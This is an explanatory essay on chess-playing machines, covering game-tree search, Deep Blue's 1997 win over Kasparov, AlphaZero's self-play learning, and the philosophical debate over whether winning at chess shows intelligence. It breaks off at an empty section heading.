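# Chess-Playing Machines as a Test of Artificial Intelligence, and Whether Winning Games Justifies Giving Machines Important Decisions

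## How chess machines choose moves, and the 1997 match

Chess-playing machines are computers, or programs on ordinary computers, that choose moves in a game of chess. In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. Since then, people have disagreed about whether skill at a game such as chess counts as intelligence, whether it gives any reason to let machines make important decisions, and how far trust in a machine's judgement should depend on understanding how it works. These questions are easier to judge with some idea of how a chess machine picks a move, and the basic method is simple enough to carry out by hand.

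### Searching the game tree

Chess is a game of perfect information, which means that both players see the whole state of play. Chance plays no part, as Lea notes in an introduction to chess programming for the British computing society BCS. A program can therefore start from any position and list every legal move, every legal reply to each move, and so on, forming a branching structure called the game tree. One step down the tree is a ply, a single move by one player, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies.

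A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would need no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, describes such a program. It scores each finished game +1 if it has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if it has lost, then works backwards up the tree. A position is worth the highest of the values one ply below it on the machine's turn and the lowest on the opponent's, because a competent opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the machine. This rule, called minimax, would solve chess completely given enough computing power. In checkers, a much smaller game, the program Chinook proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

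Chess has too many possible games for this. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the standard estimate in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. Tsan-sheng Hsu (2013) explains the arithmetic in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, lines of play. Other estimates put the number of legal moves nearer 35. Lea uses a figure of almost 36, which gives 3.7 × 10¹⁵ positions when looking just ten plies (five moves by each side) ahead. At Deep Blue's average speed in 1997, a machine would need about eleven months to examine that many positions and choose a single move.

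Shannon got round this by stopping the search after a limited number of plies and estimating which side stands better. The evaluation function makes this estimate by giving the position a score, usually in units of a pawn, without looking further ahead. A crude one adds up the values of a player's pieces, counting perhaps 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. Better ones also score factors such as king safety. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this combination of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it in 1997.

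Suppose the machine has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The program searches two plies and scores the nine resulting positions with its evaluation function. Positive scores favour the machine.

| Machine's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| B | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
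| C | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The opponent moves second, so each of the machine's moves is worth only the lowest score in its row. Move A has the highest of these three scores, +0.3, so the program plays it. Move B sets a trap that would win two or three pawns' worth of material if the opponent fell into it. A program that averaged each row would choose B, whose average is about +1.2, and would end up a pawn and a half down against anyone who found the first reply.

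The program can reach the same answer with less work by using a method called alpha-beta pruning. It works through the table row by row, from left to right. After scoring all three replies to A, it knows that A is worth +0.3. The first reply to B scores −1.5, so B is worth at most −1.5, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +0.6, so C could still be better than A. The second scores +0.1, which makes C worse than A, so the program skips the third. It still plays A, but has evaluated six positions instead of nine. As Hsu explains it, the whole idea is that one refutation is enough to reject a bad move, so if a move loses the queen, there is no need to work out what else is wrong with it.

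How much pruning saves depends on the order in which the program takes the moves. If it had taken them in the order B, C, A, it would have had to score all nine positions. With A first, and the opponent's best reply first in each of the other rows, it would have needed to score only five. The saving is much larger in a deep tree. By Lea's figures, perfect ordering cuts the effective number of moves per position to its square root, from 36 to 6. A ten-ply search then takes about 60 million positions, which Deep Blue could search in half a second. No program can order moves perfectly without already knowing the best ones, so engines (programs built only to choose chess moves) run a shallow search first and use its results to sort the moves for a deeper one.

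A search that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If the last ply is a queen capturing a defended pawn, the evaluation function counts the pawn won but not the queen lost to the recapture. Engines therefore keep searching captures past the depth limit until the position is quiet, a procedure called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played about as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplies the number of positions by two to four, whereas four extra plies can multiply it by a thousand.

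### What IBM built

Deep Blue developed from two Carnegie Mellon University machines, ChipTest and Deep Thought. In 1988, Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, and part of its team moved to IBM soon afterwards. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the version that played in 1997. It had 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. One processor searched the top of the tree and distributed the positions it reached to the others, which searched a few plies further and passed their positions to the chips. The chips usually searched another four or five plies, ran the quiescence search, and applied an evaluation function built into their circuits. Because the number of positions grows so fast with depth, the software on the processors handled less than one percent of them, although it controlled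 about two thirds of the search depth.

Popular accounts usually give Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second, which is roughly what IBM announced at the time. Campbell and colleagues report nearly that speed in quiet positions and about 100 million in sharp ones. The average was 126 million over all searches in the match that lasted more than a minute, with a peak of 330 million. The chips could in theory have searched about a billion positions a second together, but the builders estimated the full system's efficiency at around a tenth, since much of its capacity was wasted when hundreds of chips shared one search tree.

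In three minutes, Deep Blue searched all lines of play to an average depth of 12.2 plies, or about six moves by each side. This is called the "full-width" depth. Strong human players look much further ahead along a few forcing sequences, and the builders, who expected to face a champion with a complex attacking style, did not want the machine to miss them. The program therefore gave credit to moves that had no good alternative, such as the only escape from a check, and searched a line more deeply when enough credit had built up along it. In the match, such lines ran to about 40 plies. This extra searching reduced the full-width depth by about two plies.

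The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, gave each a value, and essentially added the values up. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others combined several facts. For a rook, the chip checked each file (a column of the board) for pawns of either colour, for enemy pieces blocking or guarding the way forward, and for how close the file was to the centre. It gave the rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in front of it could capture and so perhaps clear the way. Campbell and colleagues call this detail critically important in the second game against Kasparov. Many values also changed with the stage of the game, so that king safety counted fully with most of the pieces on the board but for almost nothing in an endgame.

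People wrote nearly all of this. They devised the patterns and set most of the weights, the numbers that fix how much each pattern counts. One automated tool picked out patterns whose weights seemed to make little difference, so that the team could review them. Another compared the program's choices with those of experts to adjust the weights for the pawns sheltering the king, and it showed that the hand-set values had been systematically too low. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, with help from three others, compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Outside the book, statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games nudged the machine towards moves that strong players had favoured. Databases of solved endgames covered every position with five or fewer pieces. None of the openings that the team had prepared specially for Kasparov came up in the match, and only one game came near needing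 the endgame databases.

An earlier version had already played Kasparov, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game, which was the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov won the last two and took the match 4–2. That machine was fast, with 216 chips searching 50 to 100 million positions a second, but in Hsu's view it lost because it had gaps in its chess knowledge and Kasparov was able to find them and adapt.

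The builders decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the next year on the evaluation function. They redesigned the chip, increasing the number of patterns from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and based several of the new ones on specific mistakes in the 1996 games and in practice games against Benjamin. They also more than doubled the number of chips and wrote tools for tuning the weights. The team could now change the weights in software, without a new chip, and did so between games of the 1997 match. Deep Blue improved after its defeat because its builders altered it, not because it learned as a person would.

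### Six games in New York

The rematch took place in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997, for a prize fund of $1.1 million. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, two computer scientists who followed the match in New York, describes each game. Kasparov won the first comfortably. In the second, Deep Blue outplayed him in a slow, closed position, the kind computers were thought to handle badly, and he resigned. Analysts on the internet then found that he could have forced a draw from the final position by checking endlessly. Kasparov had missed this line, which also ran slightly beyond the depth of the machine's search. He later suggested that a human player had been helping Deep Blue.

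The next three games were draws. Kasparov missed at least one win in the fourth, and in the fifth Deep Blue drew from a position that many grandmasters expected it to lose. In the sixth he played a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move, probably by getting two moves in the wrong order, and resigned after 19 moves and less than an hour of play. Deep Blue won the match 3.5–2.5, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

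Schaeffer and Plaat congratulated the team warmly but denied that the match had proved Deep Blue the better player. They thought Kasparov had played better chess over the six games but failed to use his chances. They also pointed out that the machine had met no other top grandmaster, and that IBM had been both opponent and sponsor, though they did not question the officials' honesty. Their view that Kasparov played better is a judgement about the quality of the moves, and other experts could disagree. Chess ratings make it easier to measure how little six games can establish.

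An Elo rating is a number for playing strength worked out from results. Only differences between ratings mean anything, and a difference predicts a score. If D is the stronger player's lead in points, the expected score per game is close to

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

the approximation that appears in FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* (FIDE is the international chess federation). For a player 200 points ahead, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76. That player should take about 76 points from 100 games, counting draws as half. The official table in the current regulations of FIDE (2023) gives the same figure. After each game the rating moves by the difference between the actual and the expected score, multiplied by a factor that is 10 for established players of high rank. The favourite in this example gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 2.6 for a draw.

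The same table can turn the 1997 result into a rating. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, or 0.58, which corresponds to a lead of 57 points. Kasparov was rated about 2815, so the machine performed at about 2872. Hsu gives 2875 and warns against taking it too seriously after so few games. He is right to, because if Kasparov had found the draw in the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3 and Deep Blue's performance rating would have been 2815, the same as his rating. The match showed that a machine could compete with the best player in the world under serious conditions, but not which of the two was stronger.

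Ratings also depend on which opponents a player has faced. Before the match, Hsu's team tested one chip and a small version of Deep Blue against commercial chess programs and scored 38 points out of 40, which implies a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. Hsu did not rely on this estimate because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same few weaknesses in those programs. For much the same reason, an engine's rating from games against other engines cannot be treated as a rating against human players.

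### Learning from self-play

After 1997 researchers turned to Go, a board game with far more possible moves, where minimax had never worked well. A more successful approach began in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play instead of trying every move. The AI company DeepMind combined this search with neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas whose numbers a computer tunes from examples. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1. DeepMind then took the method to chess and removed almost everything people had contributed to earlier engines.

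*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the result, AlphaZero. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, which is roughly how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 and +1, which is the expected result of the game. The search then follows many lines of play from the current position. In each line it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have done well in earlier lines, and that it has seldom tried. When a line reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the search includes that score in the averages of all the moves that led there. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that the search has tried most often.

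Averaging led to the mistake of choosing move B in the table above, but it works here because the search also picks the opponent's replies, favouring those that are good for the opponent. Trips through B would soon concentrate on the reply that scores −1.5, and B's average would fall towards that figure. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging even has an advantage over minimax, because a neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly. Minimax passes the largest error straight up the tree, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average.

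AlphaZero learned by self-play: it played against itself, knowing only the rules, and started from a network with random settings, so its first games were random too. After each game the training program compared the network's outputs with what had happened and adjusted the settings to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the value the network predicted. If it gave a position +0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first term is 0.8², or 0.64, and the adjustment pushes the prediction up. In the second term, p stands for the network's move probabilities and π for each move's share of the search's visits. If the network gave a move a 10 percent chance and the search then spent 60 percent of its visits on it, the network learns to rate that move higher. The last term only keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large.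 The search usually rates moves more accurately than the network alone because it looks ahead. Training brings the network's ratings closer to the search's, so the next search starts from better ratings, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, and passed Stockfish, the leading engine of the time, after about four. Training was this quick because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games in parallel; a single chip would have needed about five years. Even so, nobody had programmed in what a safe king looks like or that a queen is worth more than a rook.

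AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, while searching about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected to the conditions, especially the fixed limit of one minute a move, which they thought put Stockfish at a disadvantage. DeepMind ran a larger test in early 2018, with three hours for each player plus 15 seconds a move. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program won 155 and lost 6 of the 1,000 games. Pete (2018) noted in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, written for the website Chess.com, that this largely answers the complaint about time. AlphaZero also stayed ahead with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but fell behind with a thirtieth. The hardware is harder to compare because AlphaZero ran partly on a different kind of chip.

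"Crushes" is a strong word for AlphaZero's rating lead. The other 839 games were draws, so AlphaZero scored 57 percent, which FIDE's table converts into a lead of 50 points. In the 100-game match, where it lost no games, its lead was about 100 points. The best engines draw most of their games with one another, which narrows the rating gaps between them.

Engine builders have since combined the two approaches. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, set out to reproduce AlphaZero. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search but in August 2020 added a neural network as its evaluation function. The network is small and most moves change only part of its calculation, so it can run on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network was about 93 Elo points stronger than the version with the handwritten function.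 Stockfish contained both functions until 2024, when version 16.1 removed the handwritten one.

Modern chess engines still rely on search. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18, released in 2026, examines more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average. Its developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers. Its successor, Stockfish 19, gained up to another 44 points. The developers trained Stockfish 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, whereas Deep Blue's scores had come largely from grandmasters and programmers.

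## Why chess was taken as a test of intelligence

People argued about what chess revealed about machines long before a computer could play it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries a supposed chess automaton, the Mechanical Turk, toured Europe with a human player hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that it must contain a person, because it sometimes lost and a real machine would always win. Poe was right, but Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that Poe's reasoning was bad, since a machine that always wins is far harder to design than one that wins occasionally.

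By 1950 several founders of computing were proposing chess as a test of machine intelligence, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Some of the later disagreement about Deep Blue comes from treating four different ideas as one.

| Chess as | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient sign | Anything that plays chess well is intelligent | A strong player that is plainly not intelligent |
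| A necessary sign | Anything intelligent can play chess well | An intelligent being that cannot |
| A yardstick | Better chess results mean progress in AI | Results that rise while work on other problems stands still |
| A model | Chess is a simple case in which to study thinking in general | Findings that hold for chess and nothing else |

Skill at chess is not a necessary sign of intelligence, because most intelligent adults play badly and whole civilisations never had the game. A more careful claim is that an intelligent being could learn to play reasonably well, given the rules and some practice. By that standard, a machine that wins at chess has passed one test and might fail every other.

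The claim that it is a sufficient sign is much stronger, since it means that a win alone would show that a machine is intelligent. A writer in The Spectator (1955) imagined a machine that would give a position marks for development, space and pawn structure, add them up and arrive at a good move. The writer thought such a machine would be doing the equivalent of what people normally regard as thought, but doubted that anyone could build it. Shannon had published a scheme of this kind five years earlier, and Deep Blue's evaluation function was a very large version of it. Few people who have seen the arithmetic would call it thought, which suggests that the writer expected a machine that played well to be doing something more.

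### What the early researchers had in mind

Shannon treated chess mainly as a model for other problems. He conceded that getting a machine to play chess was "perhaps of no practical importance", but hoped that a solution would help solve problems such as routing telephone calls, translating languages, orchestrating a melody and making decisions in simplified military operations. He thought these problems, like chess, differed from ordinary calculation because they deal with things other than numbers, call for general principles and trial and error, and have answers that range from better to worse instead of being simply right or wrong.

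Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The moves and the goal are sharply defined, the game is neither trivial nor too difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. The other reason was that people generally believe skilful chess requires thinking, so a successful program would force them "either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow their concept of thinking. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Ensmenger concludes that Shannon regarded mastery of chess as an indicator of general intelligence. Shannon's sentence is more careful, because it leaves people the option of narrowing the concept, as many of Deep Blue's critics did. He put the question more boldly for a general audience in Scientific American in February 1950, where he asked whether a machine could be capable of "thinking" and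 used a chess program to illustrate the possibilities.

Alan Turing also began with chess. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) uses archival papers to show that it was his chosen field for machine intelligence from at least February 1946. In a 1948 report, Turing compared several fields in which a machine might show what it could do. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, because it is the most human, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. He stayed with chess and ended the report with a small experiment in which a weak player has to decide whether the opponent is another weak player or someone following a program's instructions on paper. Turing had tried a similar experiment and thought it could be quite difficult to tell.

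In October 1949 Turing took part in a seminar on minds and machines in Manchester, where the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess as a test. Polanyi held that a machine could play a routine game because it could perform any art to the extent that someone could specify its rules. Gonçalves argues that this objection, together with the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's emphasis on speech, led Turing to choose conversation as the test in his famous 1950 paper.

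Polanyi's objection is weaker than it looks because he confuses two kinds of rule. The first kind determines which moves are legal, and a machine that has only these rules plays hopelessly. Shannon played a few games against random legal moves and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves. The second kind helps a player find good moves. Shannon noted that these rules, such as maxims about open files or exposed kings, hold only statistically and that each probably has a counterexample. AlphaZero later became stronger than any human player, though nobody had given it such rules.

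In Turing's (1950) imitation game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Chess is one of several sample topics. The respondent declines to write a sonnet, takes 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the answer wrong by 100, and then faces a simple chess problem with three pieces. No single skill is necessary or sufficient in this game, because a respondent can refuse the sonnet and carry on, and the interrogator can always change the subject.

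Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, made the boldest claim for chess. In a 1958 paper on such programs, they called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger quotes these words from a 1973 article by Simon and the psychologist William Chase, but they come from the 1958 paper.

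The three men attached a condition to the sentence, which read alone makes chess a sufficient sign of intelligence. They wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued chess as a way of simulating human thought. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, say that a theory of such thought should predict how well someone will perform a given task, explain which processes the person uses and what mechanisms carry them out, and predict the incidental phenomena that come with solving problems. A program that won every game would fail as such a theory if it won in a way that no person does. In 1957 Simon forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. It took forty years, and Deep Blue won without simulating human thought.

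### The hidden premise

The 1958 claim moves from how people play chess to how a machine must play it. Written out, the argument is:

1. People play chess well by using judgement, planning and imagination, which are central to intelligence.
2. Anything that plays chess well must use the same abilities.
3. So a machine that plays chess well has those abilities.

Step 2 is the hidden premise. Step 1 gives it little support, because a task that people do one way may also be done in a quite different way. The premise was easy to accept in 1950, when every good chess player had been human.

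Studies of chess masters show how differently humans and machines choose moves. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed positions to masters and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. Shannon reproduced the record of one session, in which a master examined 16 lines of play. The lines ranged from one to nine plies (moves by one side) and covered 44 positions in all. At its average speed, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes, roughly 500 million times as many.

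De Groot also found that grandmasters chose better moves than good club players, though they did not examine many more moves or look much further ahead. The clearest difference was in a memory task. After seeing a position for a few seconds, masters could put nearly all the pieces back on an empty board, while weaker players could place far fewer.

Chase and Simon repeated this task in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing a position of about 25 pieces from a real game for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others. The master's advantage came from knowing the arrangements that occur in real games, not from a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that a familiar arrangement brings suitable moves to mind, so a master starts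 with good candidates and needs to search little.

Three people make a very small sample. Later experiments found that masters do have a slight advantage even on random boards, and that stronger players search more deeply when a position demands it. Ensmenger's summary, that people rarely think more than one or two moves ahead, overstates this research. The master in Shannon's example looked beyond four moves in at least one line, and Shannon credited world champions with combinations of 15 or 20 moves. Even so, the players in these studies examined far fewer positions than a chess machine does.

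Fast search therefore refuted the hidden premise that winning at chess requires thinking as people do. Deep Blue had chess knowledge, but it found its moves through an amount of calculation that no person could perform. In 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had believed that chess required thought, but now saw that a player could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker. A machine's wins do not show that it thinks as people do, though its own way of choosing moves might still count as intelligent for some other reason.

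### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

Treating chess as a model avoids this difficulty, since a model need not be intelligent itself. Geneticists studied the fruit fly *Drosophila* because it was easy to keep in a laboratory and much of what it taught them about heredity held for other species. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended using expensive computer time at a physics institute for correspondence chess by calling chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Ensmenger traces the comparison's first appearance in print to Simon in 1973 and finds it throughout the literature by the end of that decade.

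Like Shannon, researchers usually said they chose chess for its clear rules and moderate difficulty. Ensmenger objects that other games, including checkers and Go, also had clear rules. He attributes the choice to the customs that had grown up around chess. It was popular and prestigious in Europe and America, while few people outside Asia played Go. Its players had a standard notation, so programmers could draw on a large stock of recorded games, openings and endgame puzzles. Players also had tournaments and, from the 1950s, numerical ratings. Chess was also already part of computing culture. Turing and Shannon were keen amateurs, and employers sought chess players in early advertisements for programming jobs.

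Ensmenger also draws on Robert Kohler's history of fruit-fly research to argue that the choice of a laboratory animal affects which questions scientists pursue. The fly suited the study of heredity, and geneticists who worked with it neglected embryology. He argues that tournaments had a similar effect in computer chess by favouring deeper search.

Shannon described two strategies for a chess program. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. A type B program picks out the promising moves and follows forcing lines until the position is quiet. He expected type A to be slow and weak and preferred type B, though he did not want programmers to copy human thought for its own sake. He wrote that a computer is fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition, so it should rely more on calculation than a person does.

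Type B programs sometimes discarded the best move, and one such mistake can lose a game. Type A programs were safer, easier to write and easier to adjust, and they improved whenever someone ran them on a faster computer. After one of them, Chess 4.0, won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely gave up type B. Ensmenger exaggerates slightly in writing that performance rose in proportion to processing power. The tree multiplies with every ply, so doubling a computer's speed adds less than half a ply, even with perfect move ordering. But the gain was dependable and required no new ideas about chess or thinking.

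AI researchers had promised a great deal, so steady progress in chess was valuable to them. Each year chess programmers could point to higher ratings and wins over stronger opponents, while researchers working on language or logical deduction had nothing comparable. This mattered when the critical Lighthill report led to cuts in funding for AI research. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, which gave programmers another reason to put winning above everything else.

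### "AI as Sport"

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and worked on early chess programs, thought this had been a scientific mistake. Less than a month after Kasparov's defeat, the journal Science published his book review *AI as Sport* (1997). He compared computer chess to what genetics might have become if researchers had concentrated since 1910 on breeding flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

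McCarthy named three human methods that he believed programs would need for problems harder than chess:

- People consider only the more promising moves. Programs had largely stopped doing this in about 1969, although McCarthy later learned that Deep Blue did some of it deep in the tree.
- People can reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program did so too, but those of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times each.
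- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, study each, and then consider how they affect one another. Programs treated the board as a whole.

To show why the last of these mattered, he imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well as on a normal board because they would consider it in parts, but a program would face too many moves to search deeply. He proposed that tournaments severely limit computation, perhaps to one second a move on identical machines, so that programs would win through better ideas.

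Go programs later provided a partial test of these predictions. McCarthy held that they would have to select moves, because a position can have up to 361, and that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary". He was right about selection, since AlphaGo and AlphaZero both search selectively, which is closer to Shannon's type B than to type A. But nobody programmed AlphaGo to divide the board into parts. Its network may have learned to do something equivalent without the researchers having to work out how.

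The competitors also have a good case. Checking whether a program has captured some part of human thought is hard, whereas a tournament quickly exposes a program that does not work. McCarthy himself accepted that programs played better once they stopped discarding moves early. Competition also produced methods with uses beyond chess. Alpha-beta pruning works in any two-player game of perfect information, and Chinook used it for checkers. Programmers working on puzzles and planning adopted the chess programmers' technique of running progressively deeper searches.

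These are all search methods, however, and McCarthy's complaint was that search had displaced other methods. The ratings accurately measured progress in chess, but they were weak evidence of progress in language or reasoning. The AI researcher François Chollet later extended this objection to any measure based on skill at a single task.

Ensmenger concluded in 2011 that computer chess had produced little fundamental theory and, unlike fruit-fly research, had found no second use after its first successes. AlphaZero weakens that conclusion, since it mastered chess, shogi and Go with a single learning method. But DeepMind first developed the approach for Go, which fits Ensmenger's suggestion that a different choice of game could have taken research in a different direction. A different choice might not have led to AlphaZero any sooner, because nobody in the 1960s had anything like the computing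 power needed to train it.

### Whose idea of intellect?

The preference for chess over Go also reflected one culture's idea of what clever people do. Europeans had long associated chess with kings and scholars, and writers such as Franklin and Goethe had used it as a metaphor for other human activities. The computer industry reinforced the association by recruiting chess players, who brought their interest in the game to work. According to Ensmenger, this community assumed that mastery of chess and general intelligence were the same thing.

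Other people held views that would not have led them to start with a board game. Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that speech set human intelligence apart from that of animals, and he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it felt. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that AI researchers' attachment to games of any kind was the underlying problem, and that they should turn to machines that deal with the physical world.

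The history helps explain why so few people doubted the hidden premise. Many of the people who relied on it played chess themselves and knew how much thought it took them to play well. This criticism does not show that chess was a bad choice, since a field led by Go players might have made the same mistake about Go. Job advertisements are also only indirect evidence of what Simon or Shannon believed.

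## Whether a machine that only searches can be called intelligent

Before the 1997 match had finished, IBM said on its website that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. The company described it as superb at chess problems but less intelligent than the stupidest person, because it reacted and did not think. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997) reproduced the page on an academic mailing list the day before the last game.

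The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, suspected a commercial motive, since no company wants a reputation for building machines that humiliate mankind. But plenty of commentators with nothing to sell agreed with IBM. Their objection amounts to this argument:

1. Deep Blue chooses its moves by searching blindly through millions of positions.
2. Searching blindly is not understanding.
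3. Intelligence requires understanding.
4. So Deep Blue is not intelligent.

The conclusion follows only if "blindly" means the same thing in the first two premises, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes both true.

### Two kinds of blindness

If a blind search is one that no knowledge of chess guides, the first premise is false. Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata explained why in their half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997). Deep Blue's speed doubled between its two matches with Kasparov, which by their estimate let it search only a fraction of a ply deeper. Yet Kasparov and the watching grandmasters noticed a change in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge. The builders' account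 supports this conclusion, since the team had spent most of that year on the evaluation function.

Van Gelder reached a similar conclusion by arguing that chess has so many possible lines of play that any good machine must use rules of thumb to ignore most of them. This slightly overstates the role of chess knowledge. Deep Blue ignored much of what it did through alpha-beta pruning, which is not specific to chess. Knowledge of chess mattered more in scoring the positions at the ends of the lines.

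A search might also be blind in the sense that each step is mechanical and nothing carrying it out knows what the step is for. Deep Blue's chips added up numbers, and no chip knew that it was playing chess. In this sense the first premise is true, but the second must then mean that a process made entirely of such steps can never amount to understanding. The AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked that claim.

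### McDermott's reply

After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. He admitted his mistake in a New York Times article published three days after the 1997 match. The longer version, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), accepts that the machine was not really intelligent but rejects the usual argument for that conclusion.

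McDermott first argues that any explanation of intelligence must eventually reach parts that are not intelligent. If a psychologist explained how people think by describing a part of the brain that does the thinking, someone would still have to explain how that part thinks. He gives the example of neurons, each of which performs hundreds of tiny operations a second, none of them intelligent on its own. A truly intelligent computer would therefore look as blind as Deep Blue to anyone who watched its individual steps. If mechanical steps ruled out understanding, people would not understand anything either.

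McDermott's second point is about introspection. When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million lines of play a second, he asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so. But people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. McDermott draws a comparison with speech recognition, for which most programs of the time used a statistical method called hidden Markov models. A listener might object that he has never heard of these models and that words simply sound familiar to him, but his objection would not be evidence of how his brain recognises them.

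He then applies the point to chess. Suppose that a grandmaster's skill consists mostly of comparing the position on the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The right one "just occurs" to the grandmaster, and spectators call it insight. If a computer did the same, spectators could watch it laboriously check all 10,000 and would call it mechanical. McDermott argues that if the unconscious process yields intelligent results, and the explicit process yields essentially the same results, then the explicit process's results are intelligent too.

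The argument about parts succeeds against the second premise, but it shows only that a machine with unintelligent parts could be intelligent, not that any particular machine is. A pocket calculator has unintelligent parts too. McDermott is also right that introspection is poor evidence, but there is other evidence. Chase and Simon asked players to rebuild positions from memory, which measured what the players could do rather than what they believed about their own minds. McDermott himself tended to agree that grandmasters do not search the way Deep Blue did.

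The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), arguing that there was no evidence that Kasparov's methods were so very unlike the machine's. He reasoned that because neurons don't understand chess, any work they do must be brute force of some kind. But "brute force" in chess normally means examining an enormous number of positions, and the ignorance of neurons does not show that a brain does that. Dennett accepted that Kasparov could ignore huge parts of the search tree that Deep Blue had to work through.

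McDermott's own reason for denying Deep Blue much intelligence was its narrowness. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He thought the essence of intelligence was breadth, the ability to respond creatively to a wide variety of situations. By the end of the essay he was willing to call the machine "a 'little bit' intelligent", because it knew a great deal about one tiny area.

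McDermott also wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it does not flap its wings. Hofstadter had used the same comparison a year earlier to make nearly the opposite point. He likened playing chess to flying and thinking to flapping, so in his version Deep Blue played chess without thinking. McDermott likened thinking itself to flying. The comparison cannot settle which of them was right, because they disagreed about whether thinking is a result or one way of producing that result.

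### Meaning and method

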